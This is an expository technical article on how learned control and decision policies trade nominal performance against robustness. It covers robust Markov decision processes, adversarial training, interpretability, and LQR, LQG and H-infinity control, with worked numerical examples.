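# The trade-off between performance and robustness in learned decision policies, and the role of interpretability

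## Policies, perturbations and what counts as a trade-off

A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes at each step. Examples include the rule that turns a camera image into a steering angle and the rule inside a thermostat. Designers usually tune a policy for the conditions they expect, and its expected reward (or cost) under those conditions is its nominal performance. Its robustness is how well that performance holds under a stated set of perturbations, such as a noisier camera, a heavier load or an opponent who plays strangely. Engineers usually measure it at the worst perturbation in the set.

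Performance and robustness often conflict. When a policy is fragile, the fragility may be unavoidable for any policy that performs as well in ordinary conditions, or another policy may perform as well in those conditions and fail less outside them. Interpretability, the study of how a policy reaches its actions, is one proposed way to tell these cases apart and to fix the fragility that is avoidable.

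### Acting in a loop

A driving policy's mistakes affect the images it receives next, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't affect which photograph comes next. If the car steers slightly too far left, its next image comes from slightly too far left. If the training data held few images from that position, the next steering angle will probably be worse, and the car will move further from anything it was trained on. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this mismatch between training and running conditions by its usual name, covariate shift, and describes how small errors build up through it.

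How fast errors build up depends on the kind of action. For policies that learn only from recordings of an expert, earlier theory had shown that the error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps when actions are discrete, like chess moves or words. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, like motor commands, there are problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though the physical system is stable and damps out disturbances when left alone. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that are indistinguishable from the recordings, so copying the expert closely destabilises one of them. In the paper's simulation of such a system, applying no control ended with smaller errors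 than every learned policy tested.

The standard remedy is to collect data in the states the policy reaches. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the best-known version, DAgger, which runs the learned policy, has the expert give the correct action for each state it reached, adds those answers to the training data, and trains the policy again.

### Markov decision processes

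The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of sets of states and actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy's return is its expected total reward, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t.

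*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. It has a starting state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and otherwise to the bad one; action 2 reverses these probabilities. The system then returns to the start, collecting a reward of 1 from the good state or 0 from the bad one. A policy that picks action 1 with probability x reaches the good state with probability xp + (1 − x)(1 − p). Its expected return is that probability multiplied by γ/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. The multiplier is about 4.74 when γ is 0.9.

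If the designer believes that p is 1, the best policy always takes action 1, for a return of 4.74. If p is really 0, the same policy has a return of 0. A designer who thinks either value is possible puts both in an uncertainty set, the set of models on which the policy must perform well, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. Among policies without memory, the best one flips a coin at every visit to the start, which guarantees a return of 2.37 whichever value is true.

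### Where a perturbation enters, and who picks it

In this example the perturbation sits in the dynamics, the rule that produces the next state. There are other places for it. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks in which a tester can disturb the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, use driving to illustrate several of these:

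- **Observation.** A patch on a road sign or a noisy sensor changes the input to the policy and leaves the car where it is. The perturbation matters only if it changes the action.
- **Dynamics.** The surrounding cars change speed while the policy's car changes lanes. The car lands in a different traffic situation, so even one altered step affects everything afterwards.
- **Action.** The policy outputs one steering angle and the wheels turn by another. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two common models of this: with some fixed probability a corrupted action replaces the chosen one, or the system executes a blend of the two.
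- **Reward.** A corrupted reward signal spoils learning. Schott and colleagues leave this case aside because a finished policy no longer uses the reward.
- **Opponent.** Another agent acts in the same environment and may respond to what the policy does. One of the tasks that Gu and colleagues added has a second robot arm obstructing the first as it tries to open a door. The best-known case outside robotics is a Go-playing network that lost to an odd style of play.

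Perturbations also differ in how they arise. Random noise is untargeted. A shift is a lasting difference between training and use, as when a simulated robot's torso length changes from 0.3 to 0.5. A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging one that a search can find within stated limits. Gu and colleagues compared random and targeted disturbances by corrupting the observations of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's score fell further when a language model picked the corruption than under uniform noise from the same range, so tolerance of random noise is weak evidence that a policy will tolerate an attack. Corrupting the observations every 100 steps also did more damage than corrupting them every 500.

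Worst-case tests have the opposite weakness, since the worst case may never happen. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts adversaries that intervene at every step with methods that pick a few environment parameters, typically once per episode. Changing only these parameters often produces more plausible perturbations. A claim that a policy is robust means little without a description of the set of perturbations and how the test selected from it.

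### The trade-off curve

Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with nominal performance on the horizontal axis and worst-case performance on the vertical axis. The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, consists of the policies for which no available alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Starting from a policy on the curve, a designer can gain robustness only by giving up nominal performance. For a policy below the curve, some other available policy is at least as good on both measures and better on one, so the trade-off does not explain the policy's shortfall.

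Grand-Clément's example is simple enough that we can use it to fill in the graph. The returns below come from the formula above, with γ = 0.9 and a designer who expects p = 1.

| Policy at the starting state | Return if p = 1 (nominal) | Worst return over p = 0 and p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Action 1 three times in four | 3.55 | 1.18 |
| Coin flip | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Action 1 one time in four | 1.18 | 1.18 |
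| Try action 1, then stay with whichever action reaches the good state | 4.74 | 3.84 |
| Flip a coin once, then stay with whichever action reaches the good state | 4.29 | 4.29 |

The first four policies have no memory. The top three of these lie on the curve, where each extra point of worst-case return lowers nominal return by exactly one point. Taking action 1 only one time in four is a bad policy because the coin flip has higher nominal and worst-case returns.

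The last two policies remember what happened on the first trip, which reveals p. Grand-Clément uses the coin-flipping version to prove that the best robust policy may need memory. The version that starts with action 1 loses no nominal return compared with "always action 1", and it raises the worst case from 0 to 3.84. So "always action 1" is on the curve if the designer can only build policies without memory, and far below it otherwise. Even with memory, raising the worst case from 3.84 to 4.29 lowers the nominal return by 0.45.

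A policy that maximises the worst case may not be on the curve either. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with two possible models, the best return that any policy can guarantee is 1. Several policies achieve this, earning 1 in one model and between 1 and 2 in the other. A designer who looks only at the guarantee could pick the policy that earns 1 in both, losing up to half the available return in the second model for no added protection. This is one reason to examine several cases together. Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi (2017), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, compute policies that trade off worst, best and average performance, arguing that hedging against an unlikely worst case can reduce reward in other cases.

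The trade-off curve also depends on the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares a nominal policy with robust ones in a numerical example. With one uncertainty set, the nominal and robust policies both had a worst-case score of 90.04 at the largest perturbation, so the robust policy offered no advantage there. With a different set, the robust policy's worst-case score was 86.62, slightly above the nominal policy's 85.46.

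### Why a failure alone doesn't settle the matter

A tester who sees only the first row of the table, a policy that earns 4.74 in ordinary conditions and 0 when p changes, cannot tell whether the policies in the other rows exist. Showing that the policy is below the curve requires producing a better one, and showing that it is on the curve requires proving that no better policy exists within the permitted class. Engineers can prove this for some linear controllers. A failed search for a better policy is weaker evidence, especially with neural networks, because training may miss policies that the network could represent.

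The class of policies permitted can also determine whether a trade-off appears in less artificial problems. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof of exponential errors covers smooth, simple policies trained by any algorithm. In their simulations, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by a random, multi-step process, did better, and it improved further when it committed to several actions at a time. A roboticist who tried only simple policies might have attributed the fragility to the task rather than to the policy class.

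Some studies also report gains in both performance and robustness. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) cites earlier work in which training an opponent alongside the agent improved the agent's performance as well as its robustness to changes in mass and friction. In tests by Gu and colleagues on a simulated walking task, one algorithm for safety-constrained control scored higher when they disturbed both its training and testing than when they disturbed neither. This single result doesn't show that disturbance helps in general, but it suggests that the undisturbed policy was not the best available, since noise should not improve a policy already at the limit of nominal performance.

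### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a policy on perturbations chosen to hurt it. In a common arrangement, two learners train together. The adversary gets a budget, for instance permission to shift each sensor reading by a small amount, and learns which shifts within that budget do the most damage. The policy learns to act well despite those shifts. The adversary then adapts to the improved policy, and the cycle repeats. Schott and colleagues write the goal as

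min over π of max over δ in Δ of J(π, δ),

where π is the policy, δ a perturbation, Δ the set of allowed perturbations and J the expected cost. In words: find the worst perturbation for each policy, then choose the policy whose worst is mildest. Domain randomisation, a related method, draws quantities such as friction, mass or sensor noise at random during training and makes no search for the worst.

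Adversarial training has two limits. The first is that searching exactly for the worst perturbation is infeasible in most realistic problems, so the policy trains against the perturbations its adversary finds, and a stronger adversary may still beat it. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adversarially trained policies still contain non-robust features, meaning input patterns that influence the action and that small perturbations can exploit. The second limit is the perturbation budget. Schott and colleagues note that if it allows an extremely large set of perturbations, training ends in a policy that, like the coin flip in the table, gives every action the same probability in every state.

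### Two kinds of interpretability

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. One kind of interpretability research studies a trained network's activations, the values its units compute for a given input. Researchers examine what information the activations contain, then change some of them and check whether the output changes. The second step matters because a network can contain information it never uses.

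The other kind builds a policy that a person can read and follow, such as a short decision tree, program, rule list or linear formula. Engineers can train one directly or use distillation, which fits a simpler policy to imitate a trained network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that such policies make it easier for experts to notice and correct an agent that has learned a misleading shortcut. Making a policy readable can also lower its performance, and the best compromise between the two varies by task. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), a tree gave the best balance for the video game Pong, while a small neural network did so for a simulated lunar landing.

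Researchers have proposed three uses for these methods, one of which is locating the weakness. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a method that finds the critical moments in an episode. It substitutes random actions and learns where the substitution leaves the final reward intact; the remaining moments are critical. Locating the weakness could also help predict how a repair would affect ordinary performance. Removing the part of the network that causes a failure should do little harm if that part does nothing useful in ordinary conditions, but will probably reduce performance if the policy normally relies on it. Attackers can use this information equally well. In work that the survey covers, disrupting only 10% of the time steps, selected by such a method, substantially reduced the agent's reward.

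Interpretability might also help an expert choose a point on the trade-off curve. The nearest example, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), concerns readability instead of robustness. It plots the performance of tree policies against their complexity in a task where a reward above 200 counts as success, so that an expert can decide how much complexity the extra reward is worth. To choose between nominal performance and robustness in the same way, the expert would also need to judge which perturbations are likely when the policy is used. A readable policy might help by showing which inputs the actions depend on.

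The last task is to repair the policy. Cheng and colleagues describe methods that restart training from the critical moments of an episode. Early versions tended to overfit to those moments, so a later one mixed them with ordinary starting points. To check whether such a repair lowers the policy's score in ordinary conditions, researchers need to measure that score before and after the repair, as well as testing the policy under perturbation.

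## Linear control: what a guarantee against the worst disturbance costs

A system is linear when its next state is a weighted sum of its current state, the control action and any disturbance. Engineers can compute the best policy for such a system exactly, so they can prove that a fragile policy lies on the trade-off curve and work out how much nominal performance they would lose by choosing a more robust one. Few machines are exactly linear, but many are close to it near their usual operating condition, as an aircraft is in level flight.

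### The best policy for random noise

The standard model is

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

Here x is the state (an aircraft's speeds and angles, say), u is the control action and w is random noise that averages zero. A and B are matrices, or grids of numbers: A describes how the state changes on its own, and B how the controls move it. At each step the designer charges a cost of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where Q sets the penalty for straying from the target state and R the penalty for control effort. Both penalties are quadratic, so a deviation twice as large costs four times as much. The nominal cost is the average charge per step over a long run, and the policy that minimises it is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

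An LQR has the form u = Kx, so each control is a fixed weighted sum of the state variables. To find the weights, the designer solves the Riccati equation for a matrix P and computes K from it:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

xᵀPx is the total future cost of starting at x if no more noise arrives. The right-hand side of the Riccati equation adds the current state's cost to the future cost of taking no action this step, then subtracts the reduction that the best action achieves. No policy, linear or not, has a lower nominal cost than the one that takes this best action at every step.

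### Stability margins, and how estimation removes them

An LQR optimises only nominal cost, yet it tolerates large errors in the model. In continuous time, the system stays stable if the actuators respond more than half as strongly as the designer assumed, with no upper limit. It also stays stable if the signal to an actuator lags by up to 60°, a sixth of a cycle. Engineers call these tolerances the gain margin and the phase margin.

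*Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* explains where these margins come from. When a sine wave enters the actuators and travels once round the loop, a complex number L describes how much the loop magnifies the wave and how far it shifts it. If a modelling error brings L to −1 at some frequency, the returning wave sustains itself and the loop is on the edge of instability. An LQR always satisfies |1 + L| ≥ 1, so L never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1. L therefore cannot reach −1 if the actuators are stronger than modelled by any amount, if they are weaker but keep more than half their modelled strength, or if the error shifts the wave by less than 60°.

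Engineers still rely on the LQR's guaranteed margins. In *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), a rival design had equally large margins in the condition examined, but the LQR had the advantage that its margins hold by theorem at every flight condition a production design must cover. The guaranteed margins are a little smaller for digital LQR controllers, because they act only at intervals. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, notes that these margins approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate rises.

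All of this assumes that the policy receives the whole state, but sensors usually measure only part of it, with noise. The standard remedy is a Kalman filter, which combines the measurements with the model to estimate the full state. The designer then applies the LQR's K to the estimate. The resulting controller is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, and it has the lowest possible nominal cost when the noise is Gaussian. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

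Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two states, which *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + noise, ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + the same noise

The sensor reports only x₁, with noise of its own. The optimal design depends on two numbers. One, f, grows with the penalty on the state, and the other, d, grows with the strength of the noise driving the system; neither can be less than 4. If the actuator is m times as strong as the filter assumes, stability requires both

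1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

The first condition fails once m reaches 1 + 1/(df). Since df is at least 16, an actuator 6.25% too strong destabilises this system whatever penalties the designer chose. When d and f are both 10,000, an actuator one part in a million too strong is enough to destabilise it. If the policy could measure both states, the same system would stay stable however much stronger the actuator was.

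The LQG controller is the only policy with the lowest nominal cost here, so any repair raises that cost. A common repair is to design the filter as if extra noise entered the system at the control input. In examples like Doyle's, this can restore most of the LQR's stability margins, but the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise.

The problem also arises in real applications. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) computes LQG policies for aligning the detectors at LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. Every policy that beat the existing hand-tuned controller on both measures of performance had a poor phase margin. The margins got worse as the design put more weight on how far away the detector can pick up merging neutron stars. Adding a limit on the worst-case response improved the margins.

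### Designing for the worst disturbance

That limit comes from H-infinity control, which replaces random noise with an adversary. The adversary can choose any disturbance with limited energy, measured as the sum of the squared disturbances over time. The designer looks for the policy that minimises the worst-case energy gain, which is the largest ratio of total cost to disturbance energy that the adversary can cause. Limiting this gain also protects against errors in A and B, because such an error acts like an extra disturbance that depends on the state and the control.

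*Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) considers designs that use two measures of the closed loop's response, the H2 norm for nominal performance and the H-infinity norm for robustness. LQR is equivalent to minimising the H2 norm, while H-infinity control minimises the H-infinity norm. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) uses LQR to model an AI agent's task without a safety requirement and H-infinity control to model the task with one.

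Critics of H-infinity control usually complain that it guards against a worst-case disturbance that may never occur. According to *Robust and Gain-Scheduling H2 Control Techniques for LFT Uncertain and Parameter-Dependent Systems* (2026), it often gives up performance unnecessarily when the disturbances are random. A system with a single state is enough to show how much performance is lost.

### A worked example with one state

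Set A, B, Q and R all equal to 1, and let the noise have variance 1. The system is then xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, and under the policy u = Kx each step multiplies the state by 1 + K before new noise arrives. For K between −1 and 0, the variance of the state settles at 1/(1 − (1 + K)²). The charge at each step is (1 + K²)x², so

nominal cost = (1 + K²) / (1 − (1 + K)²).

The adversary does most damage by pushing steadily in one direction. A constant push of size 1 holds the state at 1/|K|, where the charge per step is (1 + K²)/K². So

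worst-case energy gain = 1 + 1/K².

The Riccati equation for this system reduces to P² = P + 1. Its positive solution is the golden ratio, 1.618, which gives K = −0.618. By contrast, K = −1 has the smallest worst-case gain. It cancels the whole state at every step, so no disturbance lasts more than one step.

| K | How a designer would arrive at it | Nominal cost | Worst-case energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
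| −0.5 | A poorly tuned policy | 1.667 | 5.00 |
| −0.618 | LQR | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| −0.667 | Mild protection (γ² = 10) | 1.625 | 3.25 |
| −0.758 | Stronger protection (γ² = 4) | 1.673 | 2.74 |
| −1 | H-infinity control (the limit, γ² = 2) | 2.000 | 2.00 |

The parameter γ sets the strength of the protection, as the next part explains. The policy K = −0.5 is below the trade-off curve because the LQR does better than it on both measures. For K between −0.618 and −1, improving one measure always worsens the other, so these values make up the curve for policies of the form u = Kx.

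Moving along the curve from −0.618 to −0.758 raises the nominal cost by 3.4% and cuts the worst-case gain by 24%. Continuing to −1 cuts the gain by another 27% but raises the nominal cost by almost 20%. Per unit of gain removed, the second step raises the nominal cost about seven times as much as the first.

This holds in general because the nominal cost is almost flat near its minimum, so a small change in K hardly raises it, while the worst-case gain is already falling at a steady rate. A designer who cares at all about the worst disturbance should therefore move at least slightly away from the nominal optimum. By K = −1, the nominal cost is rising by one unit for each unit the gain falls.

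A controller that protects better against disturbances doesn't always tolerate other errors better. If the designer has the wrong value for A, which describes how the state grows on its own, the LQR keeps the system stable as long as the true A is below 1.618, and K = −1 does so up to 2. But the LQR is more tolerant of errors in B, the actuator's strength. It can handle an actuator up to 3.24 times as strong as expected, while K = −1 can handle one only up to twice as strong. An engineer mainly worried about a motor that is stronger than expected would be better off with the LQR, which also has the lower nominal cost.

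### Mixing random noise with an adversary

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, found policies between the two ends of the curve by adapting adversarial training from machine learning. In their model random noise and an adversary act together:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ + δₜ

The adversary chooses the disturbance δ based on the states, controls and noise so far, including the present noise. Its average squared disturbance may not exceed a budget ε. The problem is ordinary LQR when the budget is zero and H-infinity control when there is no random noise.

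It is easier to solve a version in which the adversary has no fixed budget and instead pays γ² for each unit of energy it uses. A high price makes the adversary timid. The best policy then comes from a modified Riccati equation:

M = P + P(γ²I − P)⁻¹P

P = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

K = −(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

where I is the identity matrix. These are the LQR formulas with M in place of P on the right-hand side. M is larger than P because it includes the damage that the adversary can add after each step, so the policy works harder to keep the state small. A solution exists only while P stays below γ²I. If γ is too small, the adversary can profit without limit from ever larger disturbances. The smallest workable γ gives the H-infinity policy, and as γ grows without limit, M approaches P and the policy returns to LQR.

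In the one-state example, γ² = 4 gives P = 1.758, M = 3.14 and K = −0.758, the fourth row of the table. The adversary's best reply also has a formula:

δₜ = (γ²I − P)⁻¹P((A + BK)xₜ + wₜ)

With these numbers, the worst disturbance pushes the state 78% further in the direction it was already heading. Adversarial training of neural networks has no such formula.

To handle a fixed budget, Lee and colleagues search over γ. They start with a range that contains the right value, solve the equations at its midpoint and compute the adversary's average power. If the power is below ε, γ is too high and they keep the lower half of the range; otherwise they keep the upper half. They repeat this until the range is small enough.

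In the one-state example, the adversary at γ² = 4 uses an average power of 0.76. Against an adversary with that budget, the LQR has a cost of 6.49 per step and the controller with K = −0.758 has a cost of 6.16. Compared with the LQR, this controller reduces the cost under attack by 5% but increases it by 3.4% in ordinary conditions.

Unlike LQR, this policy depends on how strong the random noise is. With stronger noise and the same adversary budget, the search ends at a larger γ and the policy moves closer to LQR. The adversary then accounts for a smaller share of the total disturbance, so there is less reason to prepare for it.

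### What sets the price

Write K₀ for the LQR and K(γ) for the robust policy. Lee and colleagues start from an exact expression for the extra nominal cost of any stabilising K:

extra cost = Tr(Σ(K)(K − K₀)ᵀ(R + BᵀP₀B)(K − K₀))

Here P₀ is the LQR's solution of the Riccati equation, Σ(K) is the long-run covariance of the state under K, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because K − K₀ appears twice, the extra cost grows with the square of the change in policy. For large γ, the change in policy shrinks in proportion to γ⁻², so the extra cost shrinks in proportion to γ⁻⁴. In the one-state example, raising γ² from 10 to 100 lowers the extra cost from 0.0070 to 0.00006.

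Lee and colleagues then prove an upper and a lower bound on the extra cost, both of which fall as γ⁻⁴. In outline,

extra cost ≤ constant × σ²γ⁻⁴/ν

extra cost ≥ constant × σ²γ⁻⁴η²

where σ² is the variance of the random noise. The "constants" contain other properties of the system, such as the sizes of A and B. The quantities ν and η differ most usefully from one system to another.

The first, ν, measures controllability, or how easily the controls can move the state. It comes from the controllability gramian, a matrix that adds up the effects of control actions over several steps:

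W = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(Aᵀ)² + …

The smallest singular value of W, ν, is small when the controls can barely move the state in some direction. The proof shows why the upper bound is then large. The adversary has the same effect on the policy as a change in A and B that makes the system seem to amplify everything a little more than it really does. When some direction is hard to control, a small change of this kind can greatly alter the best policy.

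When the actuator's strength in the one-state example is halved to B = 0.5, the LQR has a nominal cost of 2.56 and a worst-case gain of 10.56. The H-infinity policy has 5 for both. Full protection therefore raises the nominal cost by 95%, compared with 24% when B = 1.

The second quantity, η, measures how easily disturbances move the system while the LQR is running. It is the largest singular value of another gramian, in which the disturbances take the place of the controls. When the effects of disturbances persist and accumulate, η is large and so is the lower bound. The weaker actuator also increases η, because under its LQR 61% of a deviation remains at the next step, compared with 38% when B = 1.

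The lower bound is most relevant to whether the extra cost can be avoided. K(γ) is the best policy against its own adversary, so any policy with a lower nominal cost must do worse against that adversary. The designer therefore can't avoid the extra cost by searching for a better K. In the one-state example at γ² = 4, the lower bound is 0.018, about a third of the true extra cost of 0.055.

The upper bound is less useful numerically because it contains a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. It also holds only when γ is large enough. In the one-state example, γ² must be at least 6.2, which rules out K = −0.758 and every K nearer to −1. The upper bound therefore covers only the part of the curve where robustness reduces performance slightly.

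### Two simulations

Lee and colleagues tested the role of controllability on a system with two states:

A = [1 ρ; 0 1], B = [0; 1]

The control acts only on the second state, which affects the first with strength ρ. When ρ is small, the policy has little influence over the first state. For several values of ρ, robust policies were computed with budgets from 0 to 0.1, and each was scored without an adversary and against one with a budget of 0.1.

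As ρ fell, the trade-off curves moved towards higher costs and grew wider, so robustness required giving up more nominal performance. As ρ rose from 0.3 to 1.2, better controllability steadily reduced the distance between the LQR and the robust policy. The total cost did not fall over the whole range, because past some point a stronger link between the states amplifies disturbances more than it helps the controller.

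The other test used a linear model of a Boeing 747's pitching motion, with four states and two controls. It compared four policies: H2 (the LQR), H-infinity, mixed H2/H-infinity and the new adversarially robust policy, which had a budget of 0.5. The H2 policy did best under purely random noise, and the new policy came close. The new policy did best when the worst-case adversary was added. Both of these first-place results are guaranteed by how the policies are designed.

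The third condition is more informative because none of the policies was optimal for it. Lee and colleagues let the average of the noise drift slowly up and down, like a changing wind. The adversarially robust policy had the lowest cost of the four. This result comes from a single simulated aircraft, but it suggests that preparing for a modest adversary can help against ordinary disturbances that the noise model leaves out.

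### When the policy sees only part of the state

All these results, like LQR's margins, assume that the policy receives the full state. In the extended paper *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the policy only measurements and let the adversary disturb those too.

An adversary makes the mathematics much harder. In LQG control, the engineer can design the filter and the controller separately. With an adversary, the two designs depend on each other, because the most damaging disturbance depends on both the estimation error so far and the costs to come. The solution involves a set of coupled Riccati equations, and Lee and colleagues know of no method that provably converges to it. Their own algorithm updates one group of unknowns while holding the others fixed, and works well in practice.

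They prove bounds only for estimation on its own, not for this full problem. The extra error from making estimation robust depends on observability, which is how well the measurements reveal the state, much as the performance lost to robust control depends on controllability. For a system with one state, they compared the bounds with the true extra error. The lower bound followed it closely, while the upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude. Both bounds and the true error rose when the sensor became less informative.

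The evidence for combined control and estimation comes from simulation. In the two-state system, poor controllability and poor observability compounded each other, and the trade-off was more severe than for either problem alone.

Lee and colleagues also simulated a cart balancing a pole while a camera tracks a single point on it. When the point was lower, its position gave less information about the pole's angle, and the controller sacrificed more nominal performance for the same robustness. In this model, the noise and the adversary act through the force on the cart, and the camera measures the point's position exactly, whereas a learned map from images to states makes errors.

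The last test used the true nonlinear equations of the cart and pole, with small random noise and no adversary. The adversarially robust policy did considerably better than the LQG at all three camera heights tested, and its lead grew as the tracked point moved down. A mixed H2/H-infinity policy did about as well as the robust one. No policy beats the LQG on the linear model, but that model only approximates the pole. On the nonlinear equations, the LQG was below the trade-off curve, and its fragility brought no gain in performance.

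### A price that engineers can interpret

This trade-off is interpretable in an unusual sense, because an engineer can understand both the policy, which is a table of weights, and the performance lost by making it robust. An engineer who knows A and B can compute the gramians before choosing any policy, and see which direction of the state is hard to control or which measurement provides too little information.

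That can point to a remedy outside the policy, such as a stronger actuator or a camera aimed higher up the pole. Either change shifts the whole trade-off curve, which no choice of K can do. The explanation is incomplete, because the bounds are proven only for an adversary that is penalized for the energy it uses. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the same properties determine the loss of performance when the adversary's energy is capped instead, and their simulations fit this conjecture.

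The method also applies only to systems with linear dynamics. Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities require different calculations, and a neural network policy has no gramian to inspect.

### When the model comes from data

The other large assumption is that the designer knows the model. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, studied what happens when a learner has to work out A and B from recorded runs of the system. They proved a lower bound on the extra cost of any learning algorithm in the neighbourhood of a given system. Once there is enough data, this cost is at least

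Tr(H F⁻¹)/(4N)

where N is the number of recorded runs. H measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer's model is slightly wrong, and F, the Fisher information, measures how much each run reveals about the unknown parameters.

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues applied the bound to a discrete-time relative of Doyle's example, in which a parameter s sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. As s approaches zero, the loop becomes more fragile and H grows as s^(−3/2), while the information in each run levels off. If s is a hundred times smaller, the learner therefore needs about a thousand times as much data for the same extra cost. The bound applies to every algorithm that turns the recordings into a stabilising linear policy, so a better algorithm doesn't remove the problem. Better experiments can help, and so can a better choice of sensors and actuators. The paper also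 points to earlier work on systems that no controller can make robust.

The designer may instead know A and B but have only samples of the noise. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied policies that do best against the worst noise distribution within a distance r of the sampled one. They compared the cost of such a policy under the true noise with that of an ideal policy, whose designer knew the true distribution. If r is large enough for the set to contain the true distribution, then with high probability

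cost ≤ ideal cost × (1 + 2r(2b + r)/s²)

where b is the largest standard deviation in the samples, taken over all directions, and s is now the smallest standard deviation of the true noise. The bound on the price grows in proportion to r when r is small, and with its square when r is large.

Their simulations used a two-state system over five steps. With many samples, more protection always raised the true cost, as the bound predicts. With only 50 or 100 samples, a little protection lowered the true cost. A little robustness can improve performance when data is scarce because a policy tuned exactly to a small sample fits its noise, and guarding against nearby distributions corrects some of this error.

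## Markov decision processes: computing the whole trade-off curve

The exact results for linear control depend on simple dynamics, but a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions can have any dynamics. *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2006) shows that a designer can still compute every point of the trade-off curve when only the rewards are uncertain. When the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the curve is hard to compute in general, and the policies on it may need memory.

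### Treating each state separately

Researchers call a Markov decision process robust when it has an uncertainty set in place of a single model. The standard way to find the policy with the best worst-case return is backward induction, which starts from the end of the task and works back. Suppose the designer already knows v(s′), the return that the policy can guarantee from each possible next state s′. The guaranteed return from the current state s is then

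v(s) = max over q of min over P of Σₐ q(a) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′)]

where q(a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and P ranges over the transition probabilities that the set allows out of s. If the task has no fixed end, the designer starts from any guess for v and applies the formula to every state again and again. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less.

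The formula lets the adversary choose the worst transitions out of s without regard to its choices elsewhere. That is only legitimate if the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that any allowed transitions out of one state can occur together with any allowed transitions out of another. A designer who estimates each state's transitions separately, and puts a margin of error around each estimate, gets a set of this kind. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every blend of its members, some policy without memory is best, although it may have to randomise. (An adversary that alters only what the agent sees poses a different problem, because the true transitions stay as they were.)

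Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Grand-Clément proves this with a system that earns a reward only in its starting state, and whose transitions are subject to constraints that link the states. The worst case keeps the system away from the starting state for as long as possible. If the allowed transitions permit it, the system then visits every other state once before returning. Deciding whether a network contains such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Grand-Clément also proves a converse, that backward induction gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the uncertainty set is rectangular once all weighted averages of its members are included.

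The drawback of a rectangular set is that it can make the designer too cautious. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the system is equally likely to start in either of two states, only the first reward counts, and the same unknown probability p affects both states. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 − p on average, and its alternative never does better. In the second, action 1 earns 0 and action 2 earns 2p − 1. An adversary who can set p separately in each state will choose 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and the designer can then guarantee only 0. But if p has to be the same in both, the designer can take action 1 in the first state and flip a coin in the second. The average return is then

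½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

whatever p is. Backward induction misses this guarantee because it allows a combination of errors that can't happen.

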